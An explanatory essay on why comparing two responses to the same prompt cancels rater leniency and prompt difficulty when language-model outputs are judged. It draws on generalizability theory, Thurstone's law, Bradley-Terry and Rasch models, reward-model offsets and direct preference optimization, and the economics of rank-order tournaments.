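# Pairwise comparison of responses to the same prompt as a way of filtering noise

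## What goes into a rater's judgement of one response?

Pairwise comparison is a way to judge the output of language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A rater, either a person or another model, reads a prompt (the user's request) and two responses, then picks the better one. Developers train models on these choices, and researchers use them to rank models. The main alternative is an absolute score, given to one response by itself.

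Absolute scores reflect more than the response. Some raters score everything high, and some prompts get low scores whatever the response. When one rater compares two responses to the same prompt, the rater's leniency and the prompt's difficulty should affect both responses equally, so they shouldn't change which one the rater prefers. How much noise this filters out depends on what goes into the rater's judgement.

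### From judgements to a trained model

Training a language model on human judgements is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, and Lambert (2025) describes the usual steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train the model on questions with good answers, so that it answers requests instead of continuing the text. They then collect raters' choices between responses and use them to fit a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number for how good the response is. Finally, the language model writes many new responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make text like the high-scoring responses more likely. The reward model replaces the raters in this last step, and its scores can reflect their errors as well as their preferences.

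To turn choices into numbers, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model. In the form that Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, use, the chance that a rater prefers response A to response B is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta}}$$

where $\Delta$ is the reward of A minus the reward of B. Equal rewards give a chance of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Fitting the reward model means searching for the rewards that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Only the gap between the two rewards enters the formula.

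Developers can ask a rater to score each response on its own or to compare responses. For absolute scores, Lambert offers a sample scale that runs from 1 (incorrect or unhelpful) to 5 (correct, clear and notably helpful). In a comparison, the rater picks the better response and may also mark how much better it is. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale to record both, but trained the reward model only on which response won. Comparisons are more common for training, but some are built from absolute scores. For example, developers who use UltraFeedback, a well-known dataset of AI ratings, pair the top-rated response to a prompt with a random lower-rated one.

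### The score as a sum

An absolute score is the easier of the two judgements to take apart. Let rater $r$ score response $i$, which answers prompt $p$. Then

score = quality + prompt effect + leniency + the rater's reaction to this prompt + the rater's reaction to this response + momentary error

or, in symbols,

$$s_{ri} = q_i + d_p + \ell_r + g_{rp} + h_{ri} + e_{ri}$$

Each term is a number of points above or below an overall average, and the formula leaves that average out. A village baking contest has the same structure. The organisers set a bake (the prompt), the contestants bring their entries (the responses), and judges give marks out of ten.

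| Term | Symbol | At the baking contest |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | $q_i$ | This soufflé has risen better than most of the others. |
| Prompt effect | $d_p$ | The set bake is soufflé, and the whole table gets lower marks than last year's sponges. |
| Leniency | $\ell_r$ | One judge gives everybody an extra point, every year. |
| Rater's reaction to the prompt | $g_{rp}$ | One judge can't stand coconut, and this year's bake is coconut cake. |
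| Rater's reaction to the response | $h_{ri}$ | One entry has cardamom in it, like the buns of the judge's childhood. |
| Momentary error | $e_{ri}$ | The judge takes a bite straight after a mouthful of strong coffee. |

Quality here means how good a response is compared with the usual answer to the same prompt. The prompt effect includes how good answers to that prompt generally are.

Splitting scores this way is an old practice in educational and personnel testing, where it is called generalizability theory. Li, Pan and Wang (2021), in *Using Generalizability Theory and Many-Facet Rasch Model to Evaluate In-Basket Tests*, applied it to 78 candidates for management jobs, whom five raters scored on five abilities. Their sum has terms for the candidate, the ability, the rater and each pairing of these, plus a remainder. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, applied the method to language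 models graded by other models. Anand's terms for the prompt, the judge and the judge-with-prompt pairing are $d$, $\ell$ and $g$ here. The other terms here combine effects that Anand separates. The term $q$ includes both a system's general ability and how well it did on this one prompt, and $h$ includes both a judge's general tilt towards one system's answers and its reaction to this particular answer.

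The easiest rater term to see is leniency or severity. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) re-analysed the marks that 15 trained raters gave to summaries of news articles, in data that OpenAI released with its early work on preference training. Most raters were near the average, but three were consistently lenient and three others tended to be severe. Two models of equal quality can therefore get different marks because a harsher rater read the output of one of them.

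A lenient rater raises every score, which leaves the order of the responses unchanged, but a rater's reaction to one particular response can change the order. Raters can therefore rank responses differently even when they are equally strict on average. In *Reliability of simulation-based assessment for practicing physicians*, raters watched doctors handle simulated scenarios. On one pair of scenarios, the estimated differences in the raters' average strictness were zero, but the raters still ranked the doctors differently.

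The two reactions, $g$ and $h$, are also distinct. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) has one parameter for a rater's average severity on a given test item and another for how widely the rater's biases vary from one examinee to the next. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) found something close to $h$ when they had nine language models rate social media comments for hatefulness. For comments that targeted Black people, the models with higher scores on a general capability index mostly gave lower hatefulness ratings than their overall severity would predict, and the models with lower scores all gave higher ones. Every model rated the same comments, so neither the comments nor overall severity can explain the split.

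Momentary error is the part of a score that would change if the same rater scored the same response again. In people it comes from tiredness or haste. AI judges have it too, because a language model normally generates its words partly at random. Researchers can measure it only by having the same rater score the same response more than once. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had AI judges score each school essay at least three times. Anand also ran every judgement three times, because a single run can't separate $h$ from $e$. At first, though, the service through which Anand reached the judges returned stored copies of earlier answers for 99.8% of the repeat requests, which made momentary error look like zero.

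A rater's general leniency can be confused with their reaction to a particular response. *Examining rater and occasion influences in observational assessments* looks at students on clinical placements, whose marks depended mainly on which rater they got. Because different students had different raters, the researchers could not tell whether a rater was harsh on everyone or on that student in particular.

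The sum is a simplification, partly because a generous rater cannot add a point to a response that already merits the top mark. The many-facet Rasch model, the close relative that Sachdeva and Boudol use, avoids this problem by adding the terms on another scale, the logarithm of the odds that a rater gives one grade rather than the one just below it. Some raters also keep to the middle of the scale, a habit that Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call centrality. This shrinks every difference that the rater reports, which an added constant cannot represent.

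### Two senses of a hard prompt

"Hard prompt" can mean two different things, and both end up in $d_p$. Ask a model to prove a difficult theorem, and most of its attempts may contain a mistake. The responses really are worse. Now ask for advice on the dose of a drug. The responses may be as good as the same model's restaurant tips, but a rater may deduct a point for a vagueness that would pass without comment in a restaurant tip. Here the standard has moved and the quality has not. It is useful to write the two parts separately:

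$$d_p = m_p + t_p$$

where $m_p$ is the general level of true quality among responses to the prompt and $t_p$ is the shift in the standard that raters apply to it. Only $t_p$ is an error. The other part is a fact about how well the model copes with such requests, and a developer might badly want to know it.

The two parts can also offset each other. A rater who knows that the theorem is difficult may give credit for attempting it, so $t_p$ is high even though $m_p$ is low.

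Average marks alone cannot show whether students wrote worse essays on a topic or markers expected more. One way to define the difficulty of an essay examination topic is by its mean score. Dovell and Buhr ask whether a topic with a mean of 5.1, on a scale from 2 to 8, is really harder than one with a mean of 5.3, since a gap that small may be chance. Even a large and reliable gap would leave both explanations open. To isolate a change in standard, one has to hold quality fixed. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) comes nearest to this, with a model of summary ratings in which high marks can be harder to get on one criterion than on another at equal summary quality and equal rater severity. However, this describes a shift between criteria, and raters may or may not shift their standard in the same way between prompts.

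Difficulty can also affect responses unequally. A hard theorem may greatly lower the score of a careless response and barely lower that of a careful one. The part of the drop common to both belongs to $m_p$, and the rest is a difference in quality, which the rater ought to notice.

### Shared and unshared noise

Variance measures how widely a set of numbers spreads. It is the average of the squared distances between each number and the set's average. Marks of 6, 7 and 8 have a variance of about 0.67, while marks of 4, 7 and 10 have the same average but a variance of 6. When sources of error are independent, meaning that knowing one tells you nothing about another, their variances add up. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's account of noise in professional judgement relies on this rule, as *Precision in the Face of Noise* (2024) explains for cancer doctors who outline tumours on scans. One doctor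 may draw larger outlines than a colleague on every scan (corresponding to $\ell$) and may also respond unusually to certain types of tumour (corresponding to the reaction terms). The variances of these two effects add up to the total variance.

Correlation measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together. It is 1 when they rise and fall in exact proportion, 0 when neither tends to rise or fall with the other, and −1 when one always falls in proportion as the other rises. Adding a constant to one quantity doesn't change the correlation, so one judge can be much harsher than another and still correlate equally well with human scores. Each of Sunkavalli's twelve AI judges gave Brazilian exam essays scores that correlated with human scores at between 0.47 and 0.56, but the harshest and mildest judges were 219 points apart on a scale of 1,000.

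Suppose one rater scores two responses, A and B, to the same prompt. Shared noise is error that moves both judgements by the same amount. It includes the rater's leniency $\ell_r$, the shift in standard $t_p$ and the rater's reaction to the prompt $g_{rp}$, because none of these depends on which response the rater is reading. Unshared noise is error that affects the two judgements differently. It includes the rater's reaction to the particular response, $h$, and momentary error, $e$. A bad mood that lasts through both readings is a borderline case, but it is shared because it works like a temporary change in leniency. A lapse of attention halfway through response B is unshared.

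Shared noise makes the errors in the two scores correlate. Suppose that, over many raters and prompts, the shared noise has a variance of 3 and the unshared noise on each response has a variance of 1. The errors in the scores of A and B then have a correlation of 3/(3 + 1), or 0.75. Without shared noise, the correlation would be zero, and asking the same rater about both responses would not filter out any noise.

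Which terms in the sum cancel when one rater compares two responses to the same prompt? Which remain and can still lead the rater to prefer the worse one?

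## How does comparing two responses to one prompt cancel difficulty and leniency?

Take two responses to one prompt. Response A has a quality of 6 and response B a quality of 5 (these figures include the overall average that the formula left out). The prompt lowers every score by two points. One rater is lenient and adds a point to everything, and another is strict and takes a point off. If nothing else affects the scores, they come out like this:

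| | Score for A | Score for B |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient rater | 6 − 2 + 1 = 5 | 5 − 2 + 1 = 4 |
| Strict rater | 6 − 2 − 1 = 3 | 5 − 2 − 1 = 2 |

Each rater scores A one point higher than B. But suppose the strict rater scores only A and the lenient rater scores only B, as may happen when a company sends each response to whichever rater is free. A then gets 3 and B gets 4, so the worse response wins. This happens without either rater misreading anything, because the two-point difference in leniency is larger than the one-point difference in quality. The hard prompt doesn't change which response wins in either arrangement, because it lowers both scores by two points.

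### Subtracting the sums

The same thing happens with the full formula. Let rater $r$ score both responses to prompt $p$, and subtract the score of B from the score of A, term by term:

$$s_{rA} - s_{rB} = (q_A - q_B) + (d_p - d_p) + (\ell_r - \ell_r) + (g_{rp} - g_{rp}) + (h_{rA} - h_{rB}) + (e_{rA} - e_{rB})$$

The brackets for the prompt effect, the leniency and the rater's reaction to the prompt are all zero, which leaves

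$$s_{rA} - s_{rB} = (q_A - q_B) + (h_{rA} - h_{rB}) + (e_{rA} - e_{rB})$$

Comparing two responses to the same prompt cancels a judge's bias if it affects both responses equally, but not if it favors a feature that only one of them has. Similarly, a baking judge who dislikes coconut marks down every coconut cake, so the dislike cancels when the judge compares two of them. If the judge also likes cardamom and only one of the two cakes contains it, that preference still affects the comparison.

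Difficulty and leniency cancel completely whether they shift the scores by one point or fifty, and nobody has to find out which raters are lenient. A statistical correction for severity has to estimate each rater's severity from data, and those estimates have errors.

Subtraction also shows what a less careful design would leave behind. In the table, $r'$ is a second rater and $p'$ a second prompt.

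| Who scores what | What remains, besides quality and unshared noise |
|---|---|
| One rater, one prompt | Nothing |
| Two raters, one prompt | $\ell_r - \ell_{r'}$ and $g_{rp} - g_{r'p}$ |
| One rater, two prompts | $d_p - d_{p'}$ and $g_{rp} - g_{rp'}$ |
| Two raters, two prompts | The differences in $d$, in $\ell$ and in $g$ |

Using the same prompt for both responses is enough to remove the prompt effect, and using the same rater is enough to remove general leniency. Removing the rater's reaction to the prompt requires both. The prompt effect also includes $m_p$, the true general level of responses to the prompt, so removing it discards some real information along with the error.

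The rater will prefer the worse response, B, whenever the unshared noise favours B by more than the quality gap:

$$(h_{rB} + e_{rB}) - (h_{rA} + e_{rA}) > q_A - q_B$$

With a gap of one point, a fondness for cardamom worth a point and a half is enough.

The argument so far treats a choice as if the rater had mentally scored both responses and picked the one with the higher score. But a rater who only has to choose may never think of a number. The argument therefore needs an account of how people form a preference between two responses, and psychologists had one long before language models existed.

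### Thurstone's variance of a difference

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone set out to measure qualities that no instrument can measure, such as the excellence of handwriting or children's drawings. He supposed that each specimen produces a reaction in the judge, which can be placed on a scale of excellence, and that the reaction to the same specimen varies from one occasion to the next. He defined the scale so that the reactions to one specimen form a bell curve (a normal distribution). When comparing two specimens, the judge prefers whichever produces the higher reaction at that moment.

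How often A beats B therefore depends on the difference between the two reactions. On average this difference equals the quality gap. To find its variance, let $x_A$ and $x_B$ be the amounts by which the two reactions depart from their own averages on some occasion. Then

$$(x_A - x_B)^2 = x_A^2 + x_B^2 - 2x_Ax_B$$

Now average each term over many occasions. The average of $x_A^2$ is the variance of the reactions to A, or $\sigma_A^2$, where $\sigma_A$ is the standard deviation, the square root of the variance. The average of $x_B^2$ is $\sigma_B^2$. The average of the product $x_Ax_B$ is $\rho\sigma_A\sigma_B$, because the correlation $\rho$ is by definition that average divided by the two standard deviations. So

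$$\text{variance of the difference} = \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\sigma_A\sigma_B$$

In an earlier derivation, in *Psychophysical Analysis*, Thurstone assumed that the reactions were uncorrelated, so he had only the first two terms and the errors added up. The third term matters here because a positive correlation makes the difference less noisy than it would be without one.

The chance that A wins is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point $z$, where

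$$z = \frac{q_A - q_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\sigma_A\sigma_B}}$$

Thurstone's law is this equation solved for the gap, and *Three Psychophysical Laws* has it in full on one line.

Thurstone's own example of a cause of positive correlation is mood. A judge who looks at two specimens in a mood "slightly more generous and tolerant than ordinarily" sees a little more excellence than usual in both. Thurstone had in mind, to begin with, a single judge who compares the same specimens hundreds of times. That judge's permanent leniency isn't a fluctuation at all, since it raises the average reaction to everything. Once many judges take the place of one, which Thurstone also allowed, leniency varies from judgement to judgement and raises the correlation just as mood does. (Thurstone also described an opposite effect, in which a fine specimen makes its neighbour look worse.)

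In the example at the end of the last section, the shared noise had a variance of 3, the unshared noise on each response had a variance of 1, and the correlation was 0.75. Suppose that all the shared noise comes from the rater, because a shift in standard common to all raters would cancel even if different raters scored the two responses. Each score then has a noise variance of 4 and a standard deviation of 2. Suppose also that the two responses differ in quality by one point.

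With separate raters, the errors are independent, so their correlation is zero. The difference has a variance of 4 + 4 = 8 and a standard deviation of about 2.83. A one-point gap is only 0.35 standard deviations, so the better response gets the higher score about 64% of the time.

With one rater, the variance is 4 + 4 − 2 × 0.75 × 2 × 2 = 2, and the standard deviation is about 1.41. The same gap is now 0.71 standard deviations, and the better response wins about 76% of the time. With separate raters, the responses would have to be two points apart for the better one to win as often.

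The remaining variance of 2 is entirely unshared variance, counted once for each response. But the rater still picks the worse response about one time in four, and making the raters' leniency more uniform wouldn't help.

### Why the choices don't show the correlation

If the correlation $\rho$ is the same for every pair, we can't work it out from the choices alone, so we can't learn from them how much noise the comparison removed.

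The choices for each pair give one proportion, such as 76%. That proportion determines $z$, the ratio of the gap to the standard deviation of the difference. A $z$ of 0.71 could mean a gap of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.41, as with the single rater above, or a gap of 2 and a standard deviation of 2.83, with no correlation. The scale has no natural unit, so the choices can't show which is right.

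Thurstone found a related problem when he counted equations. If each pair may have its own correlation, every new pair adds one equation and one unknown, and the unknowns always outnumber the equations. He therefore assumed one correlation for the whole series. At least five specimens are then needed, because they give ten pairs against nine unknowns: four qualities, four standard deviations and the correlation. The fifth specimen sets the zero and the unit of the scale. For practical work, Thurstone usually set the correlation to zero, and in the simplest version, Case V, he also assumed that all the standard deviations were equal.

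Mosteller (1951), in *Remarks on the Method of Paired Comparisons*, showed that the correlations in Case V need only be equal, not zero. If every specimen has the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and every pair the same correlation $\rho$, the variance of the difference is $2\sigma^2(1 - \rho)$ for every pair. Since the unit is arbitrary, Mosteller set this variance to 1, which makes every later step of the calculation the same whether $\rho$ is 0 or 0.9. Earlier researchers had therefore stated a stronger assumption than their calculations used. Mosteller thought it a great relief to need only equal correlations. It is easy to imagine attitude questions with nearly equal correlations, such as 0.34, 0.38 and 0.42, but hard to imagine a set in which every correlation is zero.

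A simpler argument doesn't assume equal standard deviations. If we add the same random amount to a judge's reactions to both responses in a pair, drawing a new amount for each comparison, the difference between the reactions stays the same, and so does the judge's choice. Choices are useful because shared noise doesn't affect them. For the same reason, a developer who has only same-prompt choices can't calculate how much noise the comparison removed. That takes other data, such as absolute scores from the same raters.

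### The logistic version

The Bradley-Terry model uses a logistic curve where Thurstone's law uses a bell curve. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) reports that the two usually give very similar results when fitted to data. One of the paper's derivations of the Bradley-Terry model is especially relevant because it starts from raters who never compare anything.

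Suppose a rater only approves or rejects each response. Let the chance of approval depend on quality, the prompt effect and leniency in the way that the Rasch model, a standard model of test results, makes the chance of a pass depend on a candidate's ability and a test's difficulty:

$$P(r \text{ approves } i) = \frac{e^{q_i + d_p + \ell_r}}{1 + e^{q_i + d_p + \ell_r}}$$

Quality here is in units of log odds, the logarithm of the chance of approval divided by the chance of rejection. To shorten the algebra, write $a$ for $e^{q_A}$, $b$ for $e^{q_B}$ and $k$ for $e^{d_p + \ell_r}$. The rater approves A with probability $ak/(1 + ak)$ and rejects it with probability $1/(1 + ak)$, and likewise for B. If the two verdicts are independent once quality, prompt and rater are fixed, then

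$$P(\text{only A}) = \frac{ak}{(1 + ak)(1 + bk)} \qquad P(\text{only B}) = \frac{bk}{(1 + ak)(1 + bk)}$$

When the rater approves both responses or neither, the verdicts don't show which is better, so set those cases aside. Among the rest, the denominators are the same and $k$ cancels:

$$P(\text{A, given exactly one approval}) = \frac{ak}{ak + bk} = \frac{a}{a + b} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(q_A - q_B)}}$$

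This is the Bradley-Terry model, and it has no term for the prompt or the rater. Hamilton and colleagues credit the argument to the psychometrician David Andrich, who published it in 1978 for two candidates who take the same test. *Random pairing MLE for estimation of item parameters in Rasch model* (2024) applies the argument to questions instead of candidates. It pairs questions that the same person answered and keeps the pairs with one right answer and one wrong. The person's ability then cancels, and the Bradley-Terry model gives the difficulty of the questions.

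If A has a quality of 1 and B has a quality of 0, the result of comparing them is the same whether the prompt effect and leniency add up to +1 or to −3.

| | Easy prompt, lenient rater (+1) | Hard prompt, strict rater (−3) |
|---|---|---|
| Approves A | 88% | 12% |
| Approves B | 73% | 5% |
| Approves exactly one | 32% | 16% |
| When exactly one, it is A | 73% | 73% |

The strict rater produces a split verdict half as often, so a developer would need more of that rater's verdicts to learn the same amount. But the split verdicts favour A at the same rate. The two responses' approval rates differ by 15 percentage points in the easy case and by 7 in the hard one, so subtracting one rate from the other would not have removed the effects of prompt and rater.

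Differences in leniency don't cancel when a different rater judges each response. If a rater with a leniency of −1 judges A and a rater with +1 judges B, the two-point difference stays in the exponent and turns A's one-point lead into a one-point deficit. When exactly one response is approved, it is A only 27% of the time.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, reach the same formula from biased comparisons. Each of their annotators adds a personal bias to the quality of each response and picks the higher total, so only the difference between the two biases affects the choice. If these differences follow a standard logistic curve across annotators, the result is the Bradley-Terry model, and if they follow a bell curve, it is Thurstone's. Both curves have a fixed width, so the rewards have no independent unit, and a one-point lead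 is measured relative to the noise that the two responses don't share.

### Raters who distort the scale

Real marks are rarely a plain sum, but if a rater distorts the marks of both responses in the same way, the distortion can't change their order.

Suppose a rater forms an impression $v$ of each response and turns it into a mark by some rule $f$. If $f$ is strictly increasing, meaning that a better impression always gets a higher mark, then $f(v_A)$ is greater than $f(v_B)$ exactly when $v_A$ is greater than $v_B$. For example, if the impressions of A and B are 8 and 3, a cautious rater might give marks of 6 and 5, and a dramatic one 10 and 1. Both put A first, although the gap is one point for the first rater and nine for the second. The rule can differ between raters and between prompts, as long as each rater uses the same rule for both responses to a prompt.

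This covers centrality, the habit of keeping to the middle of the scale, but not a rater who sees less of the difference in quality to begin with. For that rater, the gap shrinks while the momentary error stays the same size, so choices become more random. A rule that gives the top mark to every good response isn't strictly increasing, so it produces ties. A direct choice can avoid those ties because the rater doesn't have to fit the responses onto the scale.

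Sun and colleagues conclude that a developer who uses a reward model to pick the best of several responses to a prompt needs only their order, so the model can output any increasing transformation of the true reward.

### The reward model's free constant

A reward model that learns from same-prompt choices is indifferent to whatever cancels in them. Let $R_i$ be its score for response $i$. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the gap $R_A - R_B$. Now add a number $c_p$ to the score of every response to prompt $p$. It can be any number at all, say +3 for a recipe and −40 for a question about contract law. Then

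$$(R_A + c_p) - (R_B + c_p) = R_A - R_B$$

and the scores fit the raters' choices exactly as well as before. More data of the same kind won't settle the matter, because no same-prompt pair favours one value of $c_p$ over another. The training data supervise only differences, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, puts it. The zero point of the reward is arbitrary, separately for each prompt, so a recipe's score of 7 and a contract's score of 2 can't be compared without further information.

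Adding a constant to every score for a prompt does change the fit of a reward model trained to reproduce absolute scores. If the ratings are 4 and 3 and the model predicts 4 and 3, adding ten points to both predictions makes each one wrong by ten points. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) prove that this kind of training pulls the average reward for each prompt towards the average rating. They also scored responses from HelpSteer2, a public dataset with human ratings, using six reward models, and found that between 34% and 64% of the variation in scores lay between prompts, compared with about zero for the human ratings. The Bradley-Terry fit permits such offsets, but it probably isn't their only cause, because three of the six models had learned from absolute ratings.

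The arbitrary constants turn out to be harmless in the last step of training. Developers usually reward the language model for high scores and penalise it for drifting away from the model it started as, with a number $\beta$ that sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the known solution to this problem. If the starting model writes response $i$ with probability $\pi_0(i)$, the best trained model writes it with probability

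$$\pi(i) = \frac{\pi_0(i)\, e^{R_i/\beta}}{Z_p} \qquad \text{where} \qquad Z_p = \sum_j \pi_0(j)\, e^{R_j/\beta}$$

The sum $Z_p$ runs over every possible response to the prompt and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Adding $c_p$ to every reward multiplies both the numerator and every term of $Z_p$ by $e^{c_p/\beta}$, so $\pi(i)$ doesn't change. Suppose there are two possible responses, which the starting model writes equally often, with rewards of 2 and 1 and a $\beta$ of 1. The trained model writes them 73% and 27% of the time. Adding 10 to both rewards would multiply each response's numerator by about 22,000 and leave the percentages unchanged. A language model has no control over which prompt it gets, so an equal bonus for every response to a prompt doesn't favor any of them.

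Rafailov and colleagues built a training method on this cancellation. Nobody can compute $Z_p$ in practice, since it covers every text that the model might write. But the solution can be rearranged to give the reward:

$$R_i = \beta \log \frac{\pi(i)}{\pi_0(i)} + \beta \log Z_p$$

The last term is the same for all responses to the prompt, so it cancels in $R_A - R_B$. The remaining terms can be calculated from the two language models' probabilities. Developers can therefore put these probabilities into the Bradley-Terry formula and train the language model on raters' choices without a separate reward model. If the two responses in a pair came from different prompts, their values of $Z_p$ would not cancel and the method would fail.

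The result doesn't depend on the logistic curve or on this penalty. *Preference Optimization for Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2025) proves it for Thurstone's model too, with a training objective that rewards variety in the output. These proofs concern the best possible trained model, and large offsets can still slow down an algorithm that has to find that model from a limited sample of responses.

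### When the cancellation is exact

Leniency and difficulty cancel completely if the same rater judges both responses to the same prompt on the same occasion, and if the rater and the prompt each add the same amount to both scores. For an AI judge, the same rater means the same model with the same instructions. The prompt includes any earlier conversation that affects how the rater reads the responses.

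The occasion matters because a rater who scores A on Monday and B on Friday has the same general leniency on both days but perhaps a different mood. In the worked example, suppose mood accounts for one of the three points of shared variance. If the rater scores the responses on different days, that point becomes unshared. Each response then has an unshared variance of 2, the difference between their scores has a variance of 4, and the better response wins 69% of the time instead of 76%.

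Additivity is the hardest condition to check. It has to hold for the rater's impressions, though not for the marks, which the rater may distort. In the earlier example, responses A and B have qualities of 6 and 5, and the prompt's difficulty takes two points off each. If the rater gives weak responses the benefit of the doubt, adding two points to B and none to A, then A gets 4 and B gets 5. The order is wrong even though the rater, the prompt and the occasion were the same for both.

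In the formula, this kindness belongs to $h$, the rater's reaction to the particular response. Anything that doesn't cancel can be counted in $h$ or $e$, so the algebra always holds, but the subtraction removes only the noise that the two scores share. If none of the four points of variance in the worked example were shared, a single rater would pick the better response 64% of the time, no more often than two separate raters.

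## What do economic models of tournaments show about common shocks?

A salesperson's monthly sales depend on effort and on the regional economy, which raises or lowers sales for everyone there. In the early 1980s, economists studied when an employer should pay such workers by rank instead of by the amount they sell. They called anything that moves everyone's output together a common shock. It cancels out in a ranking, just as leniency cancels out in a pairwise comparison. Under some conditions in their models, however, comparing two workers gives a noisier measure than looking at one alone.

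### The hidden-effort problem

An employer usually sees what workers produce but not how hard they work. Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), describes the resulting trade-off between motivating workers and exposing them to risk. Effort is a burden, so a fixed wage gives workers no reason to work hard. Tying pay to output gives them a reason, but output depends partly on luck, so their pay does too. People who dislike risk will accept such a job only if the average pay is high enough to compensate. The employer pays this extra amount, called the risk premium, and can therefore save money by removing luck from the measure of output.

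Holmström's test for any extra piece of information is whether it adds something about the worker's effort that output doesn't already show. In his example of home insurance, suppose the owner's precautions partly determine whether a burglary happens but don't affect the size of the loss. The insurer should then charge the owner a fixed amount for any burglary and cover the rest, however large. A colleague's sales contain no direct information about this worker's effort, but they pass the test because they are evidence about the regional economy, and therefore about how much of this worker's result was luck.

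### Why the common shock drops out of a contest

Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, analysed the simplest kind of pay by rank. Two workers compete, and whoever produces more gets a prize $W_1$ while the other gets a smaller prize $W_2$. Write $x$ for a worker's effort, $\eta$ for the common shock and $\varepsilon$ for the worker's own luck. The two outputs are

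$$y_1 = x_1 + \eta + \varepsilon_1 \qquad y_2 = x_2 + \eta + \varepsilon_2$$

Worker 1 wins if $y_1$ is greater than $y_2$, which means

$$x_1 - x_2 > \varepsilon_2 - \varepsilon_1$$

The shock $\eta$ is on both sides of the comparison and cancels. (Lazear and Rosen leave it out of their basic model and add it later in the paper.)

To see how hard the workers try, let $g$ be the probability density of the luck difference $\varepsilon_2 - \varepsilon_1$. A little extra effort changes the result only when the two outputs would otherwise have been almost level, and $g$ measures how likely that is. The worker gains the prize gap, $W_1 - W_2$, in those cases, and goes on adding effort until the expected gain no longer covers the cost. Two identical workers end up making the same effort, so the density that matters is the one at zero:

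$$(W_1 - W_2)\, g(0) = C'(x)$$

where $C'(x)$ is the cost of one more unit of effort. Each worker then wins half the time, by luck alone, but a worker who slacked off would win less often.

If each worker's luck follows a bell curve with variance $u$, the difference between two workers' luck has variance $2u$, and $g(0)$ equals $1/(2\sqrt{\pi u})$. With $u = 1$, that is 0.28, so a prize gap of £1,000 makes an extra unit of effort worth about £280 to the worker. With $u = 4$, it is worth £140, and the employer has to double the prize gap to get the same effort. The variance of the common shock doesn't appear in the condition, so it doesn't affect how hard anyone works.

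Too little luck is also a problem. Nalebuff and Stiglitz, in *Prizes and incentives*, explain that when luck hardly matters, a tiny prize is enough to make extra effort worthwhile. But a worker then does even better by not working at all, which avoids all the effort and gives up only a half chance of a tiny prize. If one worker stops, the other can win with very little effort, and no stable pair of efforts exists.

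Lazear and Rosen found that when workers don't mind risk, a contest and a piece rate (a fixed amount per unit of output) can both produce the efficient level of effort. The common shock matters when workers dislike risk, because it makes their pay vary under a piece rate but not in a contest. They suggested that the shock could be a good or bad year for the whole firm, or a measurement error, as when two workers have the same supervisor and the supervisor's bias affects both alike. They compared such a supervisor to a counting machine that runs too fast or too slow. A lenient or severe rater is the equivalent when people rate responses.

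### When an opponent adds noise

Green and Stokey (1983), in *A Comparison of Tournaments and Contracts*, compare competing against someone to facing a standard that changes at random, because the opponent's output also depends on luck. Such a standard is useful if it rises and falls with the luck in the worker's own output, but otherwise it only adds more randomness.

The cost and the benefit are easy to calculate. Let $c$ be the variance of the shared noise and $u$ the variance of the unshared noise on each worker. Suppose the employer wants to work out how much effort worker 1 made, and already knows roughly how much effort to expect from worker 2. Worker 1's output alone has an error variance of $c + u$. Subtracting worker 2's output removes the shock but brings in worker 2's luck, so the variance becomes $2u$. The opponent helps only if

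$$2u < c + u \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad c > u$$

The shared noise has to be larger than the unshared noise, or equivalently the errors in the two outputs must have a correlation above 0.5.

The employer can do better by subtracting only part of worker 2's output. With a fraction $b$, the remaining error is $(1 - b)\eta + \varepsilon_1 - b\varepsilon_2$, which has variance

$$(1 - b)^2 c + (1 + b^2)u$$

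Subtracting a tenth of the opponent's output removes 19% of the common shock's variance and adds only 1% of the variance of one worker's luck. A small subtraction therefore helps whenever there is a common shock, unless the luck is overwhelmingly larger. The best fraction to subtract is $c/(c + u)$, the correlation $\rho$ between the errors, which leaves a variance of $(c + u)(1 - \rho^2)$. *Moral Hazard*, a set of lecture notes on contract theory, gives the same weight for paying two risk-averse workers. Each worker's pay should fall with the other's output by $\rho$ times as much as it rises with the worker's own.

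| Error variance when the employer uses | $c = 3$, $u = 1$ | $c = 1$, $u = 1$ | $c = 1$, $u = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The worker's output alone | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| The worker's output minus the opponent's | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| The worker's output minus a fraction $\rho$ of the opponent's | 1.75 | 1.5 | 3.75 |

In the last column, most of the noise is each worker's own luck, and a full comparison is 1.5 times as noisy as no comparison. Partial subtraction still reduces the noise a little.

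Green and Stokey proved the corresponding results for pay, assuming that workers dislike risk and that the employer chooses the best contract of each kind. If there is no common shock, paying each worker by individual output is better for the employer than any contest. To prove this, they start with a contest and work out the average satisfaction, not the average pay, that a worker would get from it at each level of output. The employer can instead promise a fixed payment for each level of output that gives the same satisfaction. The incentive to work is unchanged, but the worker no longer bears the risk of an opponent's good luck, so the employer saves the premium for that risk.

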